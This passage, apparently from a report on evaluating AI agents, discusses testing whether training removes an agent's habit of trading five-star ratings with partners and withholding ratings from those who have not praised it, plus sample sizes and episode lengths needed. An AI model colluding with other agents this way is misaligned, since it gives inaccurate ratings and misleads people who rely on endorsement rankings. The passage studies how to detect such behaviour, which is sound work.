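Before training, this agent gives five-star ratings in return for five-star ratings, even when the partner's work is bad. It also gives good work fewer five-star ratings if the partner has not rated the agent. The second habit would be easy to miss, because each rating the agent gives for good work is accurate. But it would still favour the agent's partners over equally good strangers on a site that ranks agents by number of endorsements.

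Successful training removes both effects without making the agent less generous to good work or less willing to help those who help others. Excessive training also stops the trades, but it makes the agent less generous to everyone. Both outcomes would look successful in a study that measured only traded ratings.

The test needs a reasonably large sample to show that an effect is gone. Suppose a trained agent gives five stars to 5% of bad work, whether or not the partner has praised the agent. Researchers would need about 240 independent ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than five percentage points, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

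Some games should also last long enough for a habit to form. In Luo and colleagues' game, agents never approved work without the log in the first episode, so a single episode would have made even the untrained model look safe.
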